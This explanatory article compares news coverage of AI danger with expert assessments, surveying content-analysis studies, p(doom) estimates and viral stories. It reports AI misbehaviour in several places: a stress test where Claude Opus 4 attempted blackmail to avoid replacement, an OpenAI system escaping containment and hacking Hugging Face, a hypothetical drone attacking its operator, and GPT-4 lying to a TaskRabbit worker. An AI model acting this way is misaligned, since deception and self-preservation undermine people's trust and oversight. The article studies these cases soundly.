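# Media coverage of AI danger and how it compares with expert assessments

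## Events, expert judgement, news coverage and public belief

Media coverage of AI danger is reporting on harm that artificial intelligence has done or might do, from biased software and lost jobs to the end of human life. Researchers and some journalists often complain that the more alarming stories go beyond what experts think. This matters because most people have little direct experience of a new technology, so, as *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) notes, news coverage has unusual influence over what they believe about it.

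Bode (2026) argues in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* that the press spent several weeks of 2026 falsely telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody, because the tech industry had talked it into hysteria. Marcus (2026) is more careful in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He examined the claims of Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, and found some true, some speculative and some outside Coxon's expertise. He added that the media "too rarely distinguishes". Morris (2026), in *VET*, worries about exaggeration in general and applies the same scrutiny to stories of AI doom, AI hype and AI denial.

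Critics of media coverage of AI danger compare different combinations of what happened, what experts think, what journalists report and what the public believes. A critic who says that the media exaggerate may mean that a report got an event wrong, that it accurately relayed a view most experts reject, or that readers came away believing something the reporter never wrote. Testing each of these claims requires different evidence.

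In a University College London survey in the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers to name the one thing that worried them most about the technology. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) reports that only 3% named existential risk, meaning the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently strips humanity of control over its future. Karanam, who coded most of the answers, calls the results "a clear corrective to the media hype". They do correct any impression that extinction preoccupies the whole field, but they don't show how likely researchers think it is, because a person could put the chance at one in ten and still worry more about fraud next year.

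The same team compared its worldwide sample of researchers with a 2023 survey of the British public and found the two groups closer than it had expected. Both groups picked disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime as the top three harms. According to the team, the public debate differed from both groups' ranking of harms. The two groups differed more on benefits, with 87% of researchers thinking that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public.

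Coverage can also understate the danger. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes British research in which industry supplied 33% of the distinct sources in AI stories, almost twice the share from academia, and a Canadian report that found technology news mostly optimistic, with very few critical voices. Most of that work predates the boom in chatbots. Heavy use of industry sources is also weaker evidence of understatement now that the heads of AI companies are among the people warning of extinction. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) criticises the journal *Nature* for urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". They argue that an influential journal should ask what follows if it is wrong, and that *Nature* had not weighed the harm of dismissing a real danger. Their argument does not require extinction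 to be likely. False alarms also do harm. Marcus thinks that a decade of doom talk mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful.

Much of this argument relies on p(doom), the informal name for a person's own estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out that some people mean literal extinction by "doom" while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, so two people who both answer 10% may be estimating different things. Published figures run from almost nothing to above 99%, and no scientific method exists for choosing among them. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone giving such a number is "just making a wild guess". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how the public reacts to these numbers. Among researchers,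 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something without precedent, but passengers would not board a plane if the manufacturer's head of safety gave the same figure for the chance of a crash. Deep uncertainty about whether a technology will kill people is itself a reason for alarm, so the public reaction is hardly a misunderstanding.

### Three kinds of claim

Stories about dangerous AI often conflate claims that a model did something in a test, that a deployed system did something in the world, and that future systems might kill everyone.

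Claims about tests usually come from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. With each new model, a lab publishes a system card, a document reporting the model's abilities and the results of safety tests. Some of these are stress tests, which put a model in an artificial situation designed to bring out bad behaviour. In the best-known case, from May 2025, Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and gave it invented emails showing that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Fortune (2025) explained that the set-up left the model only two real options, to accept replacement or to attempt blackmail. In most runs it attempted blackmail. The test showed that the model could behave this way under pressure, but did not measure how often it would do so in an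 ordinary office.

Some critics distrust such experiments in general. Internet Governance Project (2026) argues that most of them come from people with a vested interest in finding machine autonomy, who look for evidence of it and rarely for its limits. This criticism of their incentives has some force. But a stress test is meant to look for failure, as a crash test is, and the bias misleads people when they read the result as a measure of everyday behaviour.

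Claims about the world concern people and organisations outside the experiment. Many involve AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code or using websites. In July 2026 reporters covered the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, by an OpenAI system that had escaped its containment. The event is not in doubt, but people disagree about its cause. The Observation Deck's *Fool's Expertise* (2026), a sceptical blog post, attributes the escape to "a pedestrian failure of containment", an ordinary human mistake. That explanation may well be right, but it does not change the fact that Hugging Face was hacked.

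Claims about the future rest on argument and judgement. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, concluded that today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. That conclusion is compatible with Hubinger's estimate, which concerns future systems rather than current chatbots.

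Stress tests, real incidents and predictions of catastrophe are related. Labs run stress tests partly because a model's behaviour today may be evidence about stronger models later, and engineers can learn something from a real escape about how well containment works. But these are inferences, and a news story that goes straight from a test result to catastrophe leaves out the part that experts dispute. Critics also skip this part when they show that a test was artificial and conclude that the worry about future systems is unfounded.

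### The path of a story

A typical story starts in a paper, a system card or a researcher's post, passes through the specialist press into general news, and ends up in tabloid headlines and on social media. The story of the blackmail test took this route within about a day.

The original 120-page document includes all the qualifications. *Agentic Misalignment*, by the programmer Willison, quotes Anthropic's statement that "in these scenarios" the model "will often attempt to blackmail the engineer". Another passage, also on Willison's blog, described such extreme actions in the finished model as "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models. The likeliest explanation for the use of both "often" and "rare" is that testers had to work to find a situation that produced the behaviour, but once they had found one, it produced the behaviour most of the time.

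Specialist outlets mostly made clear that the blackmail happened in a test. The headline of Notebookcheck's *Anthropic's Opus 4 model resorts to blackmail* accurately gave the rate as 84% "of self-preservation tests", but had no room for the second passage. Without that passage, 84% looks like the model's general rate of blackmail, though it applies to only one scenario.

General news outlets varied in how prominently they disclosed that the scenario was fictional. Semafor's *Anthropic's AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) included "in simulations" in the headline. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) mentioned the fictional emails further down. Fortune's first report (2025) opened by saying that the model "often resorts to blackmail when threatened with being replaced" and described the fictional scenario in the next sentence. None of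 these articles said anything false, but a reader who stopped at the top of the Axios or Fortune article would have missed that the episode was staged.

In the popular press, *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* (Shibu, 2025) turned a result about a fictional engineer into a prediction about the reader, although the summary beneath the headline mentioned a test scenario. IBTimes UK kept the test in its headline, *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test*, but opened with a warning that the line between "tool and thinker" was growing dangerously thin. Quartz began with HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This frame, or angle, emphasises the machine's supposed will to live over the design of the experiment.

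Some of the qualifications lost in coverage would have made the story more worrying. Few headlines mentioned that the extreme behaviour was more common than in earlier models. Anthropic later tested 16 models and stressed that the problem was not unique to its own, so anyone who remembers the episode as a story about Claude underestimates how widespread the problem was.

On social media, people can see a headline without its article, and some material never passes through a newsroom. ControlAI, a British campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science series SciShow that the group sponsored drew 1.8 million. Many people now encounter the subject in videos that a campaign has paid for,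 and campaigners see this as closing an "awareness gap".

The economics of news favour shallow or sensational coverage at every stage. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee as saying that such technology stories cost less to produce and often attract more readers, while good reporting tends to appear in specialist publications. Keeping the test results private would be a poor remedy. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, wanted people both to hear about such results and to understand what they mean, but that understanding is lost as the news spreads.

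### The two statements of 2023

Two public statements made extinction a regular news subject. On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that drew 31,810 signatures, called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. On May 30, Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside" other society-wide dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

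Both lost some of their meaning as they were publicized. The letter stated that it did not call for a pause on AI development in general, but Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) had to repeat the point nine days later. With the May sentence, the change began in the publisher's own press release. The headline on Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* made much the same claim. The signatories had endorsed making the risk a priority, as a city might do with both fire and flood without holding that they are equally likely or equally bad.

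One of them, Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, gave her own estimate three years later to Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*. She said the odds were "not zero" and that anything beyond that would be guessing, but the headline included only the first part of her answer.

### Who counts as an expert

The May signatories included philosophers, economists, climate scientists and company executives as well as computer scientists. Reporters use the term "AI expert" just as broadly, and the answer they get depends largely on whom they ask.

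Machine-learning researchers, who build and study the models, are the largest group, and safety researchers, who study how such systems could fail or escape control, are a small one. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked both to rate the same statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For the claim that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. The groups had also read different things. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Safety researchers knew somewhat less about the mathematics of machine learning. Field takes the pattern as a sign that sceptics have not met the arguments, but it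 could equally well arise because people who already worry about AI choose to study its safety. The survey cannot show which explanation is right, because at most about ten of its 111 respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship.

Employees of frontier labs see systems and hear conversations that outsiders do not. Marcus accepts Coxon's account of what people inside the companies think, but doubts that such people know much about how the world works beyond their technical field. Ball (2026) goes further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. Financial interests also complicate their testimony. Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public when Hubinger posted his estimate, and some readers took the post for marketing.

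Forecasters specialise in putting probabilities on future events, but their skill can be scored only on questions whose outcomes are known, so they have no track record on extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for such predictions at all. They argue that the predictions treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hide how uncertain and divided the field is.

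Scientists outside AI know about the things an AI would have to use to kill people. Hinton predicted in 2016 that radiology would be finished by 2021, and The Observation Deck blames the error on ignorance of what radiologists do besides reading images. It argues that catastrophes involve long chains of causes across many fields, so expertise in one field does not make anyone an authority on the whole chain. The post recommends a study by the research organisation RAND, whose researchers consulted 11 colleagues: six specialists in biotechnology, two in nuclear weapons, two in risk analysis and one in climate change. They deliberately left out AI experts to avoid predicting how AI would develop. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, one RAND scientist describes pandemics and nuclear war as more tangible concerns than AI doom. RAND's method is a good way to learn what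 capabilities an AI would need to kill everyone, but AI experts are the people to ask whether anyone will build such an AI.

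## How newspapers frame AI danger, as measured by content analysis

Whether newspapers exaggerate the danger of AI is partly a quantitative question, which researchers study with content analysis, the systematic coding of a sample of news items. They pick outlets and dates, collect the articles that match a search term, write a list of questions about each article, and train several people to answer them in the same way.

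For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) found 2,485 articles containing the words "artificial intelligence" in five American newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. They randomly sampled 399 of them, in proportion to each paper's and each year's output. Three graduate students then recorded each article's topics, its tone, the people it quoted, and the risks and benefits it mentioned.

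Coders can disagree about what counts as a risk, so researchers give several of them the same articles and calculate how well their answers match. To calculate Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure, researchers divide the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected from chance, then subtract the result from 1. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually hope for about 0.8. A high score shows that the coders applied a rule consistently, but the rule may still be a poor one.

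Researchers use software to code samples that are too large to read. Some programs look for words on a list, others group articles that share a vocabulary, and in recent work a language model labels each article. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) tested how much the method matters by analysing the same coverage with both eleven human coders and software. The articles came from eight Swiss, German, British and American newspapers between November 2020 and November 2022. Both methods found that stories about technical progress were the most common. The human coders classed most of these stories as favourable to AI, while the software classed more of them as unfavourable, so a finding that coverage is negative can depend on which method was used. The human coders attributed 3% of the voices in the debate to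 politicians and the software 33%, because it counted politicians who were merely the subject of a sentence.

Content analysis cannot show whether a story is true, because coders mark "mentions a risk" for accurate and invented reports alike. It also cannot show what readers take from a story, and Chuan and colleagues state that they do not assume coverage causes opinion. Counting frightening stories cannot establish that there are too many of them, because that depends on how dangerous AI is, which experts dispute.

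### Coverage before ChatGPT

American newspapers of the 2010s treated AI mainly as a business story. Of the 399 articles that Chuan and colleagues coded, 35% had business and the economy as their main topic, while 34 (9%) had threat as their main topic. Benefits appeared in 53% of articles and risks in 48%. The share of articles that mentioned threat reached a new high in 2018.

The coders also rated how specifically each article described a risk. Articles about misuse, job losses and privacy tended to give concrete detail, while those that raised a threat to human existence, or compared AI to a runaway train, tended to be vague. This may be due to careless reporting, or reporters may have had few details to give, because in 2018 arguments about extinction concerned machines that nobody had built.

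For *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?*, Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022) analysed 1,039 articles about AI and automation published in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* between 1985 and 2020. They classified the coverage on a scale of ten frames, from "gate to heaven" to "Frankenstein monster". Over the whole period, it leaned towards optimism. The most common frames were fairly modest: AI helps people, falls short of their expectations, or causes conflict. The "Frankenstein monster" frame covers any story in which machines have seized control at the expense of "a job, a life" or human freedom, and it was especially prominent in articles about work. Its frequency therefore reflects many stories about job losses as well as any about extinction.

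Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, used software to sort 3,098 articles by frame. The articles came from *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and the technology outlets *Wired* and *Gizmodo*, and covered January 2010 to May 2021. The program also searched for words that signal four risks: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and disinformation. As a check, two people coded 210 of the articles by hand, and their frames matched the program's 90% of the time. More than half of all the articles mentioned at least one of the four risks, and the tone became more critical over the decade. Articles about governing AI rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019.

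This study shows that journalists had become more critical of AI years before chatbots made the subject widely known, and that much of the criticism concerned existing harms. Extinction was not among the four risks, so the study cannot show whether stories about it became more or less common.

### The six months after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage from the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The researchers wanted to cover the news that most people see, so they took articles from 18 of the world's most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*. The sample contains 5,846 articles and 49,120 sentences that mention AI.

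In frame semantics, the method they used, "frame" has a narrower meaning than media researchers usually give it: the type of situation that a word calls to mind, together with the roles in it. For example, the word "warning" in "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" calls to mind a frame in which somebody (the artists) warns about something (the images). A program labelled all the frames in the sentences, and the team compared how often each type occurred before and after the launch.

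The average number of articles rose from 132 to 842 a month, a little over sixfold. The paper's abstract reports tenfold growth, which these figures do not support. The share of articles containing at least one frame related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. As a share of all frames, warnings tripled and risky situations nearly doubled, while frames for catastrophe and killing showed no statistically significant change in share.

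Two members of the team also read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. Before the launch, AI was the source of the danger in about a third of them, and in the rest it was neutral or helped fight another danger. Afterwards, it was the source in about two-thirds. Much of the increase came from particular abuses such as fraud, and cheating in exams was a new worry. References to broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% of the sentences by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. These sentences mention "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without indicating whether the writer means something like fake essays or human extinction.

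Ryazanov and colleagues describe the overall shift as more cautious and "even alarmist". "Cautious" is the safer description, because an artist's warning about image generators counts as much in the numbers as a scientist's warning about extinction, and more warnings were a reasonable response to a free tool that could write convincing fraudulent emails. The unspecified threats are a better reason to criticize the coverage, because readers can't judge how serious a danger is if nobody has described it.

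The study period ended on May 31, 2023, the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so it covers reaction to the March letter calling for a pause but almost none of the reaction to the statement. Articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can, made up about 1.9% of the total both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Because the total grew, the number of these articles rose from 15 to 100. General news readers would therefore have come across the idea far more often, even though its share of AI coverage had not changed.

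### Where existential risk ranks among other harms

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* has the widest sample, with 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o identified 16,312 articles that reported some negative effect of AI and assigned each to one or more categories of effect.

| Category of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
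|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, elections, deception) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, discrimination) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (abuse material, hate speech) | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk ranked fifth of six categories, but its rank among the original twelve is unknown because the researchers kept only those the model could recognise reliably. For some of those six, more than a third of the model's labels still differed from the human coders' labels. The existential category is broader than extinction and also includes wars that start after people lose control of AI systems. The percentages exclude articles that mention no harm. Existential risk appeared in slightly under 3% of all 42,853 articles.

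These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that doom dominated the news about AI, at least up to late 2024. Stories about doom could still have had a large audience, though. Seven per cent of the sample is about 1,200 articles, and the count gives every article equal weight, even though a few of these on front pages may have reached more people than hundreds of items in the business section.

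This 7% is not comparable with the 3% of researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey who named existential risk, because each researcher could choose only one worry, while an article could mention any number of harms.

Outlets on the political right gave existential risk more coverage than those on the left (9.1% of articles compared with 6.8%). *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a six-country study by the same researchers, explores this divide further. The two studies cover the same months and use similar methods, so they are not independent. The comparison of left and right uses 7,893 articles from American sites, only about 6% of which came from sites on the right.

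Stories about the safety and failings of AI systems were a minor part of the coverage on both left-wing and right-wing sites. Those on the left wrote about chatbots whose "crude guardrails" break easily, while those on the right wrote about extinction or a "loss of control over human civilization". The researchers give examples of this difference but no counts, so it still needs to be tested.

The study also found that discrimination and toxic content featured in 36% of articles from right-leaning sites and 25% from left-leaning ones, the reverse of what most people would expect. This is because the category covers stories that few readers would think were about the same problem. Right-leaning sites complained that AI was biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning sites reported on a pregnant Black woman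 whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match, and on software that rejected mortgage applicants of colour.

### Why the verdicts differ

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) describes elite American newspapers as cautious in their coverage of AI. It analyzes 208 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* in which AI was the central topic. Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. Few writers promised a revolution, and more reported that AI had failed to live up to earlier promises. Over half of the articles mentioned its technical shortcomings. One *Wall Street Journal* headline read "Why artificial intelligence isn't intelligent". Five articles raised the possibility of mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

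The articles in this study are older than its publication date suggests. They ran from July 2021 to June 2022, during a lull in coverage that ended with the launch of ChatGPT. Vicsek and colleagues think that stories of catastrophe multiplied after the launch, so their finding does not contradict the shift that Ryazanov and colleagues measured. In this study, "hype" means grand promises about what AI will achieve, together with growing media attention, so a newspaper could avoid hype and still frequently publish stories about doom.

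The result also depends on which newspapers were sampled. *The Wall Street Journal*, a business daily, supplied 100 of the 208 articles, and benefits dominated in 58 of those. In the other two papers combined, costs dominated in 50 articles and benefits in 37. Without the *Journal*, the sample of elite coverage would have leaned towards the costs of AI.

In the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes the arrival of ChatGPT. They also reject the view that journalists simply hyped AI. They say the newspapers presented AI as inevitable but its course as undecided, with governments, companies, experts and citizens fighting over it. They call this "technological drama" and regard journalists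 as actors in it as well as its narrators.

Comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons or climate change were common in all three newspapers. The scientists and executives who signed the 2023 statement also put AI alongside nuclear war, so these comparisons are not necessarily the journalists' own exaggerations. Magalhães argues that reporters who treat AI as inevitable serve the interests of the large technology companies, and that they should have given more space to people who want to resist it. This objection can apply even to an article that describes every risk accurately, if it leaves out the possibility that people might decide against the technology.

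Some researchers still think that journalism hypes AI. *AI Hype in Journalism* (Dodds, Mine and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to a special issue of *Digital Journalism*, treats hype as "a pervasive system". It argues that hype grows out of newsroom habits, the algorithms that distribute news, the prestige of technical experts and the promises of the tech elite. This claim about the whole system could be true even if most articles are sober, because a sceptical article still adds to the attention that AI receives.

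The most recent articles coded in these studies date from October 2024, before the blackmail test of May 2025 and the events of 2026. The studies therefore cannot test Bode's charge of hysteria.

### The tabloids

People who complain about alarmist coverage often have tabloids in mind, but researchers have studied tabloids least. Ryazanov and colleagues criticise earlier work for relying on quality newspapers, above all *The New York Times*. For example, only 14 of Chuan and colleagues' 2,485 articles came from the tabloid *New York Post*, so a proportional draw would have put about two *Post* articles among the 399 they coded.

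Later studies include more tabloids but mix them with other outlets. Ryazanov and colleagues included the *Daily Mail*, the *Daily Mirror*, *The Sun* and the *New York Post* among their 18 sites. Zai and colleagues paired a tabloid with a quality paper in each of their four countries (the tabloids were *The Sun*, the *New York Post*, Germany's *BILD* and Switzerland's *Blick*) but pooled the results. Neither team reports how the tabloids' tone differed from that of the other outlets.

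Some of the popular sites' AI coverage was frivolous. Before ChatGPT, more than a fifth of the sentences that humanised AI, by seeming to give it a mind or a voice, came from one type of celebrity story, with lines such as "Here's what AI thinks she'll look like at 50, 60, and 70." After ChatGPT, humanising sentences fell from 3.2% to 2.3% of all sentences about AI, although their number rose about fivefold as coverage grew.

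Roe and Perkins (2023), the closest thing to a study of popular headlines, analysed 671 British news headlines about ChatGPT and AI from January to May 2023. Ryazanov and colleagues report that the study noticed the press trying to demystify the technology. Vicsek and colleagues cite it as a sign that concerns and risks were receiving more emphasis than before. Both can be true, since an article that explains how a chatbot works may also explain its faults. Allaham and colleagues note that Roe and Perkins found no strong polarisation between left and right.

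A study of headlines misses any qualification that appears further down the article, as some did in coverage of the blackmail test. Roe and Perkins also looked at British media as a whole, so their results cannot show whether *The Sun* is more alarmist than *The Guardian*.

Quality newspapers print startling headlines too. On June 15, 2022, after a Google engineer said the company's chatbot was sentient, *The Washington Post* ran an opinion column headlined "If Google's AI is truly alive — now what?" Two days later it published a reply by two former Google researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, headlined "We warned Google that people might believe AI was sentient. Now it's happening." Tabloids may well print more headlines like the first and fewer like the second, but there is little evidence for this.

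### Who gets quoted

Newspapers quote sources from companies more than any other group. People from business appeared in 65% of the articles that Chuan and colleagues coded, scientists in 29%, and other experts, such as ethicists, in 24%. Vicsek and colleagues found someone connected to a company in 155 of their 208 articles and an activist in only 8. Reporters can also rely on a small group of scientists. Ryazanov and colleagues describe earlier research on 30 years of British and American coverage, in which the ten most cited AI scholars received 70% of the media space.

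Zai and colleagues had human coders record who put forward each interpretation of AI. Journalists accounted for 63% of the interpretations, business people for 13%, scientists for 11.5% and politicians for 3%. A few journalists also write a large share of the articles. Nguyen and Hekman found that one reporter, Cade Metz, had written close to 200 of the pieces in their sample, for *Wired* and *The New York Times*. The slant that some critics blame on industry sources may therefore come partly from reporters themselves.

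The tone of an article varies a good deal with the people in it. Vicsek and colleagues give these figures for their three newspapers:

| Source quoted in the article | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company or business | 155 | 51.0% | 30.3% |
| Expert outside a company | 134 | 43.3% | 34.3% |
| Former company employee | 32 | 31.3% | 56.3% |
| Government or politician | 35 | 14.3% | 62.9% |
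| Activist | 8 | 12.5% | 87.5% |

Whether sources have a personal stake in the product seems to matter more than what type of employer they have. When everyone quoted had a stake in the AI system under discussion, 71% of articles stressed its benefits. When nobody quoted had a stake, or the article quoted nobody, 12% did. University researchers could be as enthusiastic as executives when describing something they had built.

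The choice of story may explain much of the link between an article's sources and its tone, because a reporter will call the company about a product launch and a campaigner about a wrongful arrest. The link therefore doesn't show that the sources produced the tone. Journalists can also add criticism of their own, which is why 38% of *New York Times* articles that quoted only people with a stake still emphasised the costs, compared with 7% at *The Wall Street Journal*.

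In Vicsek and colleagues' American articles, politicians appear mostly alongside costs and risks. In the American and European sample that Zai and colleagues coded, politicians who spoke about AI mostly presented it as progress that would help the economy. The findings may differ because the samples cover different countries, and also because Vicsek and colleagues classified whole articles while Zai and colleagues classified what each speaker said. An article about a proposed law can focus on risks while quoting a minister who praises the technology. Zai and colleagues found that campaigners, ordinary citizens and experts from outside science were the most critical group. When this group talked about AI in sweeping terms, they were more often apocalyptic than euphoric.

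All of this coding of sources stops before the end of 2022. Ryazanov and colleagues found that in the following six months, sentences about AI contained more quotation and more mentions of executives and political leaders. They did not examine who made each statement, so their figures cannot show how many of those executives were warning about AI and how many were promoting it.

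## Viral stories that began as tests, demonstrations or thought experiments

Checking whether an alarming story is true requires tracing it back to the experiment, speech or website it came from. Together, five of the best-known stories about dangerous AI contain four kinds of error.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Invented event | The reported event did not happen | The US Air Force drone; some Moltbook posts |
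| Omitted set-up | The event happened, but the account leaves out what people did to bring it about | GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA; some reports of the blackmail test |
| Wrong motive | The account gives somebody a reason they did not have | Facebook's chatbots |
| Misleading headline | The article is accurate but its headline is not | Other reports of the blackmail test; some reports on Moltbook |

These are hand-picked cases, so they cannot show how common such errors are in news about AI. People remember them partly because the reporting was wrong, and a test that reporters described correctly would probably not have made the list.

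### Facebook's negotiating chatbots

*Deal or No Deal?* (2017), a paper from Facebook's AI research laboratory, describes programs that learn to bargain in English. The researchers gathered many negotiations between people and trained programs to produce the most likely human reply. The programs bargained much better once the researchers trained them to get a good deal instead. But rewarding good deals doesn't keep the language readable, so two programs that practise on each other can drift into repetitive strings of words that no person would write. The researchers considered this a nuisance, and their plans for future work included making the programs' speech more varied "without diverging from human language".

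By the end of July 2017 the drift had become international news. Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* said the reason was that "things got out of hand", and noted that Elon Musk had called AI the biggest risk. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), an exasperated rebuttal, quotes *The Sun* ("Are machines taking over?") and Australia's Seven News, which called the episode an "artificial intelligence emergency".

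Facebook issued no statement, but Dhruv Batra, one of the project's researchers, attacked the coverage in a post on July 31. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) adds that the team had only reprogrammed the bots, and that programs had invented languages before. Another researcher, Mike Lewis, said that "our interest was having bots who could talk to people". The Independent repeated that remark and also said the company had shut down the chats, so "shut down" was at worst a loose term for changing an experiment. The serious error was the headlines' implication that the researchers had panicked, when they had stepped in because the output was no use to them.

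The programs had learned to feign interest in an item so that giving it up later would seem like a sacrifice. None of these headlines mentioned this result, though it had more to do with trust.

### The drone and its operator

In late May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone that attacked its own operator. The test he described was never run. In his account, the drone had orders to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had the final say over each strike. The drone had learned in training that destroying the sites was the preferred outcome, so when the operator's refusals got in the way, it attacked the operator.

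Hamilton presented this as something that had happened. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* quotes him as saying "We were training it in simulation". The society's written summary of the conference, which Willison (2023) copied on June 1, also referred to "one simulated test". PC Gamer's headline described the drone going rogue and killing its simulated operator, a fair paraphrase of what the society had published.

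On June 2 the society added a notice to its summary, which Full Fact reproduces in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. According to the notice, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke", and the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Some outlets then corrected their stories, as Jalopnik did in *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*.

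The thought experiment had therefore been described as a real event before any reporter covered it. Journalists relied on the officer in charge of testing AI and on a professional society's account of the speech, which is better sourcing than most viral stories have. A call to the Air Force before publication would probably still have stopped the story.

Hamilton's hypothetical described a realistic kind of failure. Engineers have documented many cases of "specification gaming", in which a trained system satisfies the letter of its instructions in a way its designers did not want. Even *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a UK AI Security Institute review that is sceptical of research on deceptive AI, acknowledges a large literature on the problem.

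### GPT-4 and the hired worker

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the non-profit Alignment Research Center tested whether an early version could operate independently. In *The TaskRabbit example*, the group gives a step-by-step account of a run involving CAPTCHAs, the visual puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. The researchers told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a login for TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs, along with the false name Mary Brown and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no browser, so a researcher did the typing and clicking.

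The worker opened the account. When the model tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and proposed passing it to a second copy of itself, which would have been no better at solving it. A researcher replaced this idea with a hint that the worker could solve the puzzle. The worker did, but another appeared, and the worker asked, half-joking, whether "Mary" was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then claimed to have a vision impairment, a lie nobody had suggested. The worker sent the answer and the model left a five-star review and a 10% tip, but the CAPTCHA had expired by the time the model returned to the login page.

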